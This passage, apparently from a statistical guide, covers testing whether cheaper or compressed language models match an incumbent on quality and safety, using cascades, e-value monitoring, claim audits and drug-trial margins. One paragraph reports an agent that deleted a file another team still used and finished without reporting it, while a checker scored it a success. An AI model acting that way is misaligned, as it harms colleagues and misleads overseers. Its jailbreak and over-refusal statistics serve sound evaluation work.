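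*PAC Reasoning* (2025) gives a procedure for switching between a model that reasons at length and a cheaper one that answers directly. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The procedure keeps the cheaper model's answer if its uncertainty score is below a threshold. The user supplies both models, the uncertainty score, a measure of loss, the largest tolerable average loss ε, an error rate α, a calibration set of typical requests and a fixed list of possible thresholds.

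Calibration starts with the lowest threshold, at which the cheap model answers the fewest requests. The procedure estimates the average loss and adds 1.645 standard errors, for α = 5%, to get an upper bound. If the bound is at most ε, the procedure moves to the next threshold. It stops at the first threshold whose bound exceeds ε and uses the previous one. The invented example below has 1,000 calibration requests and a tolerance of 3%.

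| Threshold | Requests the cheap model answers | Losses per 1,000 requests | Upper bound on the loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 5 | 0.9% | continue |
| 0.2 | 60% | 14 | 2.0% | continue |
| 0.3 | 75% | 22 | 2.96% | continue |
| 0.4 | 85% | 31 | 4.0% | stop and use 0.3 |

The procedure guarantees, with probability at least 1 − α, that the true average loss is at most ε. Trying several thresholds needs no multiple-testing correction because the true loss can only rise with the threshold. The procedure can choose an unsafe threshold only if it passes the lowest unsafe one, which happens with probability at most α.

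The tolerance is stricter than a margin of the same size. For tasks with a correct answer, the method counts a loss whenever the expensive model is right and the composite system is wrong, and it does not offset these losses with tasks where only the composite system is right. The team's candidate has 70 losses and 60 gains in 1,000 tasks, so its net loss is 1 percentage point, but its loss by this measure is 7%. A cascade with a 3% tolerance would have to send many of those 70 tasks to the expensive model.

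*PAC Reasoning* tests the method on MATH-500 with two versions of Qwen3-4B and a 3% tolerance. Over 100 random splits of the data, the average loss was 2.1%. The system called the expensive model for 21% of requests and saved 38% of the tokens (the units of text that suppliers charge for). The saving excludes the cost of calibration and varied widely between splits, with a standard deviation of 23 points. A version that compared the tolerance with the estimated loss instead of its upper bound had an average loss of 3.5%, which is above the tolerance.

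The guarantee holds only if the calibration requests are drawn independently from the same population as later requests and the upper bound is valid for that population. The user also has to fix the models, the score and the loss measure beforehand, and recalibrate if any of them changes. A poor uncertainty score reduces the saving but does not invalidate the guarantee. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, 2026) gives a related guarantee for multiple-choice questions and cascades of more than two models. Its method computes a set of plausible answers and accepts a model's answer only when the set contains exactly one.

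These guarantees apply to averages, so, like a pooled benchmark score, they can hide losses in particular groups. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied the method from *PAC Reasoning* to ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, with an 8% tolerance. The average loss was 6.0%, but the loss on the largest puzzles exceeded the tolerance. Setting a separate threshold for each group brought that loss within the tolerance but reduced the token saving from 28% to 11%. On GPQA, separate thresholds increased the saving from 9% to 14%, because an easy group no longer shared a threshold with a hard one.

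The guarantee holds with 95% probability for each group separately. If there are ten independent groups, the chance that at least one exceeds its tolerance could be as high as 40%. A team that wants 95% confidence in all ten can calibrate each at an error rate of 0.5%. Huang and colleagues also cite a proof that no method can give such a guarantee for every individual request unless it sends nearly all requests to the expensive model.

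### Monitoring after the switch

Requests change after a switch, and suppliers update their models, so the team has to keep checking. Suppose it sends a random sample of requests to both models and computes an ordinary 95% interval for the net difference after every batch. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, so the chance that at least one of them misses grows with every batch.

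| Number of equally spaced looks | Chance that at least one interval misses the true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

If a team keeps checking the results indefinitely, the chance of seeing at least one misleading interval approaches 100%. A team that raises an alarm at the first bad interval will eventually reject a good model, and a team that stops testing at the first favourable interval will accept bad models too often.

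Researchers running drug trials often plan a few looks at the data and set stricter limits for the early ones. In the O'Brien–Fleming design with three looks and a total one-sided error of 2.5%, the result must be at least 3.47 standard errors from the null value at the first look, 2.45 at the second and 2.00 at the third, compared with 1.96 for a single test. *Overrunning in clinical trials* describes a non-inferiority trial that used this kind of design, with 198 patients and a look after every 66. The new drug was shown to be non-inferior at the first look, but most of the planned patients had joined by then, so the sponsor still analysed the full sample.

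A deployed model has no planned last look. The e-values from the section on margins can handle this, because an analyst can update them after every request. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the candidate's true loss exceeds 2 pp. After each request that both models answer, the team updates the gambler's wealth:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + 0.2 × (loss − 0.02)],

where the loss is 1 if only the incumbent succeeds, −1 if only the candidate does and 0 otherwise. A loss multiplies the wealth by 1.196, a gain by 0.796 and a tie by 0.996. If the true loss is 2 pp or less, the wealth does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore look after every request and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the true loss is 5 pp, with 9% losses and 4% gains, the wealth typically reaches $20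 after about 860 requests.

If the candidate performs well for months, the wealth shrinks to almost nothing and would take a very long time to recover after a new fault. To avoid this, the team can restart the wealth at $1 each month and raise the alarm at $240 instead of $20. The chance of a false alarm over a year is then still at most 12/240 = 5%, and detecting a 5 pp loss takes about 1,570 requests.

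*Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses such bets to adjust the threshold of a cascade while it runs. The cheap model's loss can be measured only when the expensive model also answers, so the method sends a random share of the confident cases to the expensive model too. If that share is 5%, each sampled case counts 20 times. For each possible threshold, a gambler bets that the loss is below the tolerance, and the system raises the threshold to that value only when the gambler's wealth is large enough. If the requests are independent draws from one population, then with probability at least 1 − α the loss stays within the tolerance at every moment.

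In one experiment where requests became harder over time, the original method's fixed threshold let the loss exceed the 5% tolerance, while the adaptive version called the expensive model more often and stayed within it. For changing requests, Yu and colleagues prove only a weaker guarantee. It covers a weighted average of the loss over all requests so far and requires a stricter rule for raising the threshold. They recommend the simpler rule in practice because it saves more and kept the loss within the tolerance in their experiments. A long good period can hide a recent fault in the weighted average, so the team should check recent requests separately.

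Paired monitoring ends when the supplier withdraws the incumbent. The team can then have people check a random sample of the candidate's answers and bet in the same way that its failure rate exceeds a set level, such as 18%. An alarm would show that failures have risen above that level. The cause could be harder requests or a worse model, so the team would have to rerun the candidate on saved tasks to see whether the model had changed for the worse.

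## What published claims of equal quality report

A buyer who cannot rerun an evaluation has to judge a substitution claim from what the developer published. Singh studied how much developers of compressed models disclose and how far the public data can support their claims. Singh surveyed public evaluation records, audited published claims and ran an experiment with two compression methods.

### What public evaluation records can settle

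Singh's survey covers item-level results for the 1,707 model-task pairs mentioned earlier. The median discordance rate was 12.0%, while the median net difference, ignoring sign, was 2.2 pp. In 128 pairs, accuracy was identical but results differed on individual items. The most extreme case was a compressed copy of a model with 7 billion parameters, tested on 198 geography questions. The copy got 34 questions wrong that the original got right, and 34 right that the original got wrong. Both scored 42.9%, although their results differed on a third of the questions.

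The table separates the older records of volunteers' compressions from one vendor's newer ones.

| | Older records | Newer records |
|---|---|---|
| Model-task pairs | 1,398 | 309 |
| Median discordance rate | 13.7% | 4.8% |
| Median net difference | 2.6 pp | 0.9 pp |
| Equivalent at a 2 pp margin | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| Significantly different | 26.5% | 6.1% |
| Neither | 69.2% | 77.7% |

The last three rows add up to slightly more than 100% because 11 pairs are both equivalent and significantly different.

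Singh concludes that the typical evaluation cannot establish what developers claim in release notes. This is too harsh on developers, because Singh counts each of MMLU's 57 subjects as a separate task. These subjects supply 94% of the older pairs and average 246 questions each. At 14% discordance, a 90% interval on 246 questions extends 3.9 pp to each side, so the data could not establish equivalence within 2 pp even if the measured difference were zero. On all 14,042 MMLU questions, the interval would extend only 0.5 pp to each side. A claim about the whole benchmark can therefore have much stronger support than the table suggests.

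The small tasks also inflate the net differences. On 246 questions, two equally accurate models with 14% discordance would typically differ by about 1.6 pp by chance alone. Singh emphasises that discordance is about five times the net difference, but this ratio depends on the number of questions, because with more questions chance contributes less to the net difference while the discordance rate stays about the same.

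The records are also a selected sample. Volunteers chose which older models to submit to a public leaderboard, and the vendor evaluated its own newer ones. A software fault initially removed many older pairs, particularly those whose compressed model was later re-evaluated. Correcting the fault raised the share of significantly different pairs in the older records from 17.5% to 26.5%. Singh therefore presents the survey as a description of the public record, not of compression in general.

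### An audit of 16 claims

Singh preregistered the audit, writing down the search rules and fixing the list of claims before calculating any results. The search covered papers on compression methods, official model cards, and documentation and blogs from makers of software that runs models. A source qualified if its prose or a table caption presented a compressed model as equal to its original or negligibly different. Qualifying claims included "near-lossless" and recovery of at least 98% of the original's score.

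The search found 17 claims, 16 of them eligible. None stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number, but it was always a measured result, not a limit on the acceptable loss. None of the sources released item-level results for the tasks its claim rested on. Three Red Hat model cards released item-level results, but only for other benchmarks.

Singh could not assess five claims numerically. Two gave their main evidence only as a chart, two lacked results for the original model, and one used a graded score for image captions, whereas Singh's method requires each answer to be marked right or wrong. Of the other 11 evaluations, 10 had enough items for a 2-percentage-point margin. The exception, from the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, had 1,838 items and needed 2,010.

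That exception depends on an assumed discordance rate of 13%, because the paper does not report one. Below 11.9%, the evaluation would meet Singh's requirement. However, Singh's formula gives too little power for a two-sided equivalence test, as explained earlier. With the corrected formula, the GPTQ paper would need about 1,890 items even at 8.8% discordance, the lower quartile of the rates Singh considered. The other ten evaluations would still be large enough.

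Singh does not call any of the claims false, and the audit gives no reason to. It tests whether each evaluation was large enough, not whether the data establish equivalence. The missing margins in 16 selected sources also cannot show how common the omission is elsewhere.

For large evaluations, a buyer can sometimes check the overall claim without item-level results. One Red Hat model card lists average scores of 73.44 for a compressed Llama model and 73.79 for the original, on benchmarks totaling 42,701 items. If every item counts equally, even an unpaired 95% interval for the difference runs from only about −0.9 to +0.2 pp. The interval would be wider if the average gives small benchmarks the same weight as large ones. The buyer would still need item-level results to measure discordance or find groups of questions on which the compressed model does worse.

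The audit's headline count was initially one undersized evaluation, at the 2 pp margin. Singh then treated each source's largest reported difference as its margin, which raised the count to five, and excluding the image-caption claim reduced it to four. Singh later withdrew this reading and returned to one. A developer that measures a loss of 0.15 pp has not committed to a 0.15 pp margin, which would require about 180 times as many items as a 2 pp margin. The dated protocol and amendments record these changes, but they also show that preregistration left an important choice open.

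Singh used two language-model sessions to extract the claims and resolved disagreements between them by rereading the sources. No one else checked the extraction, and Singh did not record the model or prompts. Only 16 of the 17 claims were eligible because one extracted "quotation" was a sentence the model had composed from a table. Singh also searched the full text of every source for language about tolerances, so the absence of margins is better supported than it would be by the extraction alone.

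### When the calibration sample decides the winner

Singh's experiment compared GPTQ with another compression method, AWQ. Both reduce a model's weights to four bits each and use a small calibration sample of text to limit the loss of quality. Singh drew five random samples of 128 web-text passages and gave both methods the same samples. The experiment covered four models on two benchmarks.

Changing only the calibration sample reversed the ranking of GPTQ and AWQ in five of the eight combinations. Singh's preregistered threshold for calling the ranking unstable was three. The table gives GPTQ's accuracy minus AWQ's. The standard errors are calculated from the average discordance between the two methods.

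| Model and benchmark | Lowest to highest difference (pp) | Standard error (pp) | Ranking reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MMLU | −2.9 to +1.2 | 0.4 | yes |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | −11.1 to −8.0 | 1.7 | no |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | −9.1 to −0.9 | 0.4 | no |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K | −0.5 to +3.5 | 1.4 | yes |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | +0.1 to +1.2 | 0.3 | no |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | −2.3 to +2.2 | 1.3 | yes |
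| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | −4.7 to +1.8 | 0.4 | yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | −3.6 to +2.3 | 1.3 | yes |

The two reversals on MMLU are convincing because the differences at both ends of the range are more than three standard errors from zero. The three on GSM8K are weaker evidence because Singh used only 1,000 questions, and in each case the difference at one or both ends is within two standard errors of zero.

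Averaging over calibration samples made the ranking more stable. When Singh resampled the calibration runs and the questions, the ranking of the averages reversed in less than 5% of resamples for six of the eight combinations. But Singh had only five runs to resample, so this result cannot establish that five are enough in general.

For a buyer, the variation within one method matters more than which method performs best. The MMLU accuracy of the GPTQ copies of Llama 3.2 3B varied by 6.4 percentage points across the five calibration samples, more than three times a margin of 2 percentage points. A test of one compressed copy therefore supports a claim about that copy, not about every copy made with the same method. If a supplier compresses the model again with new calibration text, the buyer should treat the result as a new candidate.

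### Scoring can matter more than compression

Changing the answer filter raised GSM8K accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% because of how the small Qwen model formatted its answers. The stricter filter rejected 617 of 1,000 answers, including 336 that were correct but had a dollar sign before the number.

In a follow-up on 200 GSM8K questions, Singh changed the scoring or prompt settings of the same uncompressed model. Depending on the setting, 24% to 46% of the results switched between right and wrong. Compressing the model switched an average of 28.7%. Turning off the chat template, which formats a prompt as a conversation, lowered accuracy by 10 percentage points on GSM8K but raised it by 4.5 points on 400 MMLU questions.

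This was an exploratory test of one model, so the effects may differ in size for other models. It still shows that formatting can distort a comparison. If a candidate writes "$18" where the incumbent writes "18", a strict filter will count the difference in formatting as a loss in mathematical ability.

### A five-line reporting standard

Singh proposes that every claim of equal quality should do five things:

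- state the margin;
- run a paired equivalence test at that margin;
- report the discordance rate beside the net difference;
- compare the number of items with the number required;
- release the item-level results.

The item-level results are the most useful of these, because a reader can use them to calculate the discordance rate and run the paired test at a different margin. The required number of items helps with planning but adds little once the report includes a confidence interval, which reflects the evaluation's precision.

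Singh illustrates the standard with two compressed copies of Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K. AWQ scored 0.58 pp below GPTQ on average, with 9.1% losses and 8.5% gains. The 95% interval, from −2.24 to +1.34 pp, extends beyond the 2 pp margin. However, the example omits the equivalence test that the second item requires, and Singh says there is no verdict for this comparison.

The standard also omits the prompt settings and scoring rule, even though Singh's own experiment shows how much they can matter. It doesn't require a reason for the margin either, so a developer could meet all five requirements with a margin of 10 percentage points that no user would accept.

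### Claims that a cheaper model matches a larger one

The same questions apply when the candidate is a different model rather than a compressed copy. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* uses a listening test to compare a 1.5-billion-parameter candidate with GPT-4o mini at turning requests such as "make it warmer" into loudspeaker equaliser settings. The paper describes the training as distillation, but the small model learned from about 90,000 user judgments, not from a larger model's answers.

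Twelve people wrote requests, and the researchers kept 30. Eleven of those people later rated both models' results without knowing which model had produced each. The small model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale, and GPT-4o mini averaged 2.92. The researchers ran the equivalence test described earlier (margin ±0.25 points, 90% interval +0.002 to +0.229) only after an ordinary test had found no significant difference (p = 0.095).

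The paper calls the margin predefined but gives no dated record of it. It justifies 0.25 as stricter than half the standard deviation of the ratings (0.44). The half-standard-deviation rule reflects how widely the ratings vary, not how large a difference listeners would notice or mind.

The interval is probably too narrow. The analysis allows for strict listeners and difficult requests, but it assumes that the difference between the models is the same for every request. If one model chooses a poor setting for a request, all 11 listeners are likely to rate it lower. If the differences that two listeners report for the same request had a correlation of 0.1, the variance would double and the 90% interval would widen to about −0.05 to +0.28, which fails the equivalence test. Any correlation slightly above 0.04 would also make it fail.

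The small model would still pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.25 points, which matters more to someone who wants a cheaper replacement. But the study lacks a negative control. Adding the randomly chosen settings from an earlier data collection to the listening test would have shown whether the listeners could recognise poor results.

The table compares this claim with two from earlier sections, by Doubleword and by Iyer and colleagues.

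| Claim | Margin | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B audio model matches GPT-4o mini | ±0.25 rating points | 30 requests, 11 listeners, equivalence test | Differences may vary by request |
| Qwen3-235B matches GPT-5.2 (Doubleword) | none | 1,319 questions, total scores | Benchmark near its ceiling |
| GPT-5.3-chat with a new system matches GPT-5.2 (Iyer and colleagues) | ±5 pp, set before the test | 635 rules, equivalence test | Rules come from only seven families |

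Doubleword has the largest sample but the least analysis, and could strengthen its claim by publishing the results for each question. The audio study and Iyer and colleagues both ran suitable tests, but their samples contain fewer independent observations than their total sizes. The clearest evidence discussed so far on a distilled model is the test by Kübler and colleagues, in which a pruned and distilled Llama model lost more than 2 percentage points.

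### Reasons for the margins

Even when researchers state a margin, their reason for it may be weak. Aledhari and colleagues call their 5 pp margin pre-specified, but they justify it with a result from the same study, the gap of 30 to 48 pp (depending on the subject) between the two best models and the other eight. A difference of 5 pp could also matter to someone choosing among the eight similar models, however large the gap to the best two.

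Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the margin in their test of reasoning prompts, 5 percentage points, equals the threshold they use elsewhere for an effect of the models' preferences, so passing the equivalence test does not rule out an effect close to that threshold.

Reporting results at several margins can make the choice of margin less important. Ternovtsii and Bilak found ten pairs of model variants equivalent at a margin of 0.03 on the loss scale. All ten also passed at 0.05, but only five passed at 0.02, so the evidence for equal quality is incomplete for readers who need the stricter standard.

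### Reporting in drug trials

Published drug trials nearly always state a margin but often do not explain it. *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials* (Wangge, Klungel and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 232 trials. *Non-Inferiority Trials* (Sengul, Escobar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 823 trials of drugs and other treatments from two publication years. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues, 2025) compared published trial reports with the trials' entries in a public registry.

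| Review | Published trials | Stated a margin | Explained the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wangge and colleagues | 232 | 97.8% | 45.7% |
| Sengul and colleagues, 2014 trials | 316 | 94.3% | 36.7% |
| Sengul and colleagues, 2019 trials | 507 | 95.1% | 56.8% |
| Reinaud and colleagues | 208 | 94.2% | 41.3% |

No source in Singh's audit stated a margin, but the contrast with the reviews is partly due to sampling. The reviewers searched for trials described as non-inferiority trials, whose authors already knew they needed a margin, while Singh searched for any claim of nearly equal quality. A fairer comparison is the count by Greene and colleagues, in which 23% of medical reports on equivalence used an appropriate test with a boundary set beforehand.

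A published margin also does not prove that the researchers set it in advance. Reinaud and colleagues found that only eight (3.0%) of 266 trials completed between 2010 and 2015 listed the margin at registration. Another 20 added it after they had finished collecting data on the main outcome. Of 327 trials registered in 2022 and 2023, 9.2% listed a margin at registration. The researchers may have recorded their margins earlier in unpublished protocols, but readers of the registry cannot check this. Reinaud and colleagues recommend making the margin a required field.

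Trial reports often omit other information that would help readers judge a margin. In the review by Sengul and colleagues, only 3% of the 2014 trials and 5% of the 2019 trials stated how much of the older treatment's effect the margin would preserve. In the review by Wangge and colleagues, 6% of trials included a placebo arm to check assay sensitivity, and 3.9% discussed whether the older drug still worked as well as in earlier trials. Reporting generally did not improve after a 2006 guideline on non-inferiority trials.

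Investigators concluded non-inferiority in about 90% of the trials reviewed by Wangge and colleagues and about 78% of those reviewed by Sengul and colleagues. Trials with 80% to 90% power would produce similar rates if the treatments were equally effective, so these high rates do not by themselves suggest that the margins were too wide.

A plot of the confidence interval and the margin would let readers check the conclusion, but fewer than a quarter of the trials reviewed in *The evolving role of placebo in non-inferiority trials* included one. In a 2021 trial described in the review, researchers declared the heart drug bisoprolol non-inferior to placebo with a margin of −1.38, but the published interval ran from −1.67 to +2.49, so it included losses larger than the margin. The interval is not symmetrical around the estimate, so it may contain a typing error, but as printed it does not support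 the conclusion.

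## Showing that a cheaper model behaves no less safely

A candidate that passes a quality test may still behave worse than the incumbent, because most quality benchmarks contain no harmful requests or attackers. It may more often help with harmful requests, follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, invent sources, cheat on tasks or refuse harmless questions.

Some quality scores even reward bad behavior. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a case from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026. An agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A script that checked only the free space would have recorded a success.

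Accuracy can also fail to reveal fabrication, because most automated metrics count "I don't know" as an error. Verint faced this problem. If two models are both 83% accurate, the incumbent might answer "I don't know" to 12% of questions and give a wrong answer to 5%, while the candidate gives a wrong answer to all of the remaining 17%.

### Non-inferior safety in medicine

Drug regulators treat safety as a separate objective. For EMA, demonstrating non-inferior safety means showing that a new drug does not cause an unacceptably large increase in the risk of an adverse reaction compared with an existing drug, a placebo or no treatment. The margin can't come from a preserved fraction, since the ideal number of adverse reactions is zero, so someone has to judge how much extra risk is acceptable. EMA usually prefers to compare risk against the best available treatment. A team whose current model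 is unusually easy to misuse should therefore also compare the cheaper model with a safer one.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once set numerical limits of this kind for diabetes drugs. Turner (2020), in *FDA's New Guidance for Industry Addressing Evaluation of the Safety*, traces them to a 2007 analysis that linked the drug rosiglitazone to heart attacks, with an odds ratio of 1.43 and a 95% interval from 1.03 to 1.98. In 2008, the FDA asked makers of new diabetes drugs to compare rates of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death between treated and control patients. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% interval for the risk ratio had to be below 1.8. If it fell between 1.3 and 1.8, the maker would very likely have to run a large trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

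The FDA withdrew these limits in its 2020 draft guidance, *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus*, because no completed trial had found an increased risk of events caused by blocked blood flow, and some had found a reduced risk. The draft instead asks for at least 4,000 patient-years of exposure to the new drug and for minimum numbers of older patients and patients with heart or kidney disease. The original concern about rosiglitazone had also eased, and Turner notes that the FDA lifted its prescribing restrictions on the drug in 2013.

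Ruling out a 30% increase in risk was expensive. *Evaluation of Consistency of Treatment Response Across Regions* describes the LEADER trial of the drug liraglutide, which recruited 9,340 people in 32 countries and took about six years to report. Running another few thousand prompts is far cheaper, and some compressed models do behave less safely than their originals. The reasons for dropping the limits in medicine are therefore weak reasons to drop them for AI models.

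Under the FDA's 2008 guidance, an independent committee also decided which events counted. A team comparing models can similarly have reviewers judge possible failures without knowing which model produced them. The trials included high-risk patients so that enough events would occur to measure the risk, and a team can likewise add prompts that provoke more failures.

### Margins for rare failures

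Suppose the incumbent gives harmful help on 0.1% of prompts. With a margin of 2 percentage points, a candidate that gives harmful help on 2% of prompts, twenty times as often, would pass. Over a million prompts, that would mean 20,000 harmful answers instead of 1,000.

A cheaper model can get through a safety test without a failure and still have a higher failure rate than the incumbent. If its true failure rate is p, it gets through n independent prompts without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n. For 1,000 prompts with no failures, the bound is about 0.3%, three times the incumbent's rate of 0.1%.

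To show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the team needs 3,000 prompts without a failure. Many good candidates would not pass this test; a model with a true failure rate of 0.05% would fail at least once 78% of the time. A larger test can allow some failures and still show that the rate is below 0.1%. With 19,440 prompts and up to 12 failures allowed, the same model would pass 82% of the time.

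To compare two models, the team can put the margin on the ratio of their failure rates. If each model fails f times, the logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of about √(2/f). For 80% power when the true rates are equal, a 5% error rate and a limit of R on the ratio, the required number of failures per model is

f = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (ln R)².

| Limit on the ratio | Failures needed per model | Prompts per model at a 0.1% failure rate | Prompts per model at a 1% failure rate |
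|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 180 | 180,000 | 18,000 |
| 1.5 | 75 | 75,000 | 7,500 |
| 1.8 | 36 | 36,000 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 26 | 26,000 | 2,600 |

If half of each model's failures occur on prompts where the other model also fails, about 13 failures per model, rather than 26, can rule out a doubling of the failure rate. Using provocative prompts also reduces the number of prompts needed. A model that fails on 5% of them produces 26 failures in roughly 500 prompts, although the ratio between the two models' failure rates may be different on ordinary prompts.

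A team could also spread out the testing by following the FDA's two stages. It could rule out a ratio of 1.8 before a limited release, then collect the extra failures needed to rule out 1.3 before switching every user.

When harmful answers are rare, a judge model's false alarms can hide a doubling in their rate. If the judge flags 1% of safe answers as harmful, a rise in the true rate from 0.1% to 0.2% appears as a rise from 1.1% to 1.2%. People should therefore check every flagged answer.

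When failures are common, a ratio limit becomes too loose. If the incumbent fails on 64% of prompts, no candidate can fail on twice as many, so every candidate would satisfy a limit of 2. The team can instead set two limits, for example at most 1.5 times the incumbent's failure rate and at most 2 percentage points above it. The ratio limit is stricter when the incumbent fails on less than 4% of prompts, and the difference limit is stricter above that.

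### What two model cards support

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 compares this small, fast model with larger and older Claude models on single requests. The table shows rates of harmful responses, converted from the card's rates of harmless ones.

| Model | Harmful answers to prohibited requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.62% | 0.02% |
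| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71% | 0.02% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.24% | 0.08% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.28% | 4.26% |

Anthropic reports "no statistically significant difference" in harmful answers between Haiku 4.5 and its predecessor, Haiku 3.5. Haiku 4.5 in its default mode gave harmful answers 2.1 times as often. If the system card's margins of error are 95% limits, the interval for that ratio runs from 0.9 to 5.1, so the data are compatible with a fivefold increase.

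A buyer who wants to save money is more likely to replace Sonnet 4.5 with Haiku 4.5, and the evidence for that switch is better. On these prompts, the ratio of harmful answers (Haiku to Sonnet) is 0.87, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.38, which excludes a 50% increase.

The other tests in the card gave mixed results. Haiku 3.5 did better than Haiku 4.5 on single requests but worse in conversations of up to 15 turns. In those conversations, Haiku 3.5 failed up to 25% of the time in some risk areas, while Haiku 4.5 failed at most 5% of the time in any area. When testers asked for arguments on both sides of political issues, Haiku 4.5 treated the sides substantially differently in 10% of cases, compared with 3.3% for Sonnet 4.5. A buyer who cares about even-handedness therefore has a reason to hesitate that is not reflected in the rate of harmful answers.

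Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card, reports changes from Gemini 3.6 Flash but not the underlying rates. Text safety violations rose by 1.17 percentage points and unjustified refusals by 0.84, and the card describes the two models as similar. That rise in violations would more than double a rate of 1% but increase a rate of 20% by only about 6%. Google DeepMind adds that reviewers found the losses to be overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. This helps readers judge severity, but they can't calculate a bound on the serious failures without counts.

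### Users who try again

A failure rate per prompt is a poor measure of what a determined user can get by trying repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Failure rate per attempt | At least one failure in 10 attempts | At least one failure in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
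| 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |

A candidate that fails on 2% of attempts instead of 1% would pass a 2-point margin in a large enough test. After 100 attempts, though, its chance of having failed at least once is 23 points higher than the original model's. With still more attempts, both chances approach 100% and the gap closes, but the candidate remains easier to break because an attacker needs 50 attempts on average instead of 100.

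Gray Swan's chemical misuse test measures the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons breaks a model's safeguards. That chance is 1.4% for OpenAI's flagship GPT-6.2 Astra and 2.3% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The difference is less than one percentage point, but over ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 13% for Astra and 21% for Sol.

However, real attempts are not independent. A model with a 1% failure rate might fail every time on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, so that repeating a prompt gains the user nothing. Or it might fail 1% of the time on every prompt, so that a user who repeats a prompt 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. A test that collects one answer per prompt cannot distinguish these cases.

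People also differ greatly in skill. Across 26 models in Gray Swan's public competitions, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% of which broke a safeguard. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded at least once. If the attempts had been independent and evenly spread, at about 1,260 each, almost everyone would have. The average success rate therefore overstates the danger from a typical participant and understates it for a skilled one.

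The team can measure the effect of repeated attempts by sampling many answers to each prompt. If 3 of 200 answers to a prompt are harmful, ten answers chosen at random from those 200 will include at least one harmful answer 14% of the time. The team can average this probability over the prompts for each model and apply the ratio limit to the averages. It should base the number of attempts on the number a user could make, given rate limits and how quickly the service suspends abusive accounts.

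Repeated sampling doesn't account for users who learn from each refusal and change their approach. To test for this, the team needs skilled testers who attack each model for the same amount of time without knowing which one it is.

### When to test the worst category

An average over all categories of harm is a suitable measure of failures that users run into by accident. If a model sometimes invents sources, for example, users encounter these in proportion to how often they ask for sources, so an average weighted by real requests reflects their experience. The candidate's worst category matters more than its average when someone causes the failure deliberately, because a user who wants harmful help chooses what to ask, and an attacker who plants instructions in a web page chooses which weakness to exploit.

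Suppose a test has ten categories with 1,000 prompts each, and the incumbent fails ten times in every category. The candidate fails eight times in each of nine categories and 25 times in the tenth, biological weapons. It has fewer failures in total, 97 against 100, but it fails two and a half times as often in the category where a failure could do the most harm. Anthropic found a milder version of this pattern. The topics on which Haiku 4.5 gave more harmful answers than its predecessor were mainly scientific, such as biological and radiological weapons, and Anthropic judged the information far too general to use.

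The team should name its critical categories in advance, as with groups of users, rather than look for the highest failure-rate ratio in the results. With ten categories and about ten failures per model in each, the highest ratio would typically be about 2 even if the models were equally safe. A separate test that rules out a doubling of the failure rate in a named category needs about 26 failures per model in that category. This is practical for two or three categories but seldom for fifty.

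### Refusals in both directions

A model that refuses every request will pass any test of harmful answers. The team therefore needs to show that the candidate gives no more harmful answers than the incumbent and refuses no more harmless requests. For example, Haiku 3.5 has the lowest rate of harmful answers in Anthropic's table but by far the highest rate of needless refusals. It refused a question about the warning signs of radicalisation that parents should know.

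Fewer refusals of harmless requests can also be a bad sign. The candidate may be better at recognizing harmless requests, or it may be more willing to answer anything. A drop is therefore a reason to look closely at its responses to harmful requests.

Compression can make a model refuse more or less often, and averaging across models hides this. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording. On average, the models refused 18.6% of the prompts at full precision (16 bits per weight) and 19.1% at 4 bits. But the refusal rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 in the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B. The change was statistically significant in four models, with increases in two and decreases in two.

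At 8 bits, none of the changes was significant. The largest was 3.6 points, a net change of nine answers on 250 prompts. Even if no other answer had changed, the 95% interval for that model would extend to almost 6 points, so the result does not show that 8-bit compression leaves refusals intact.

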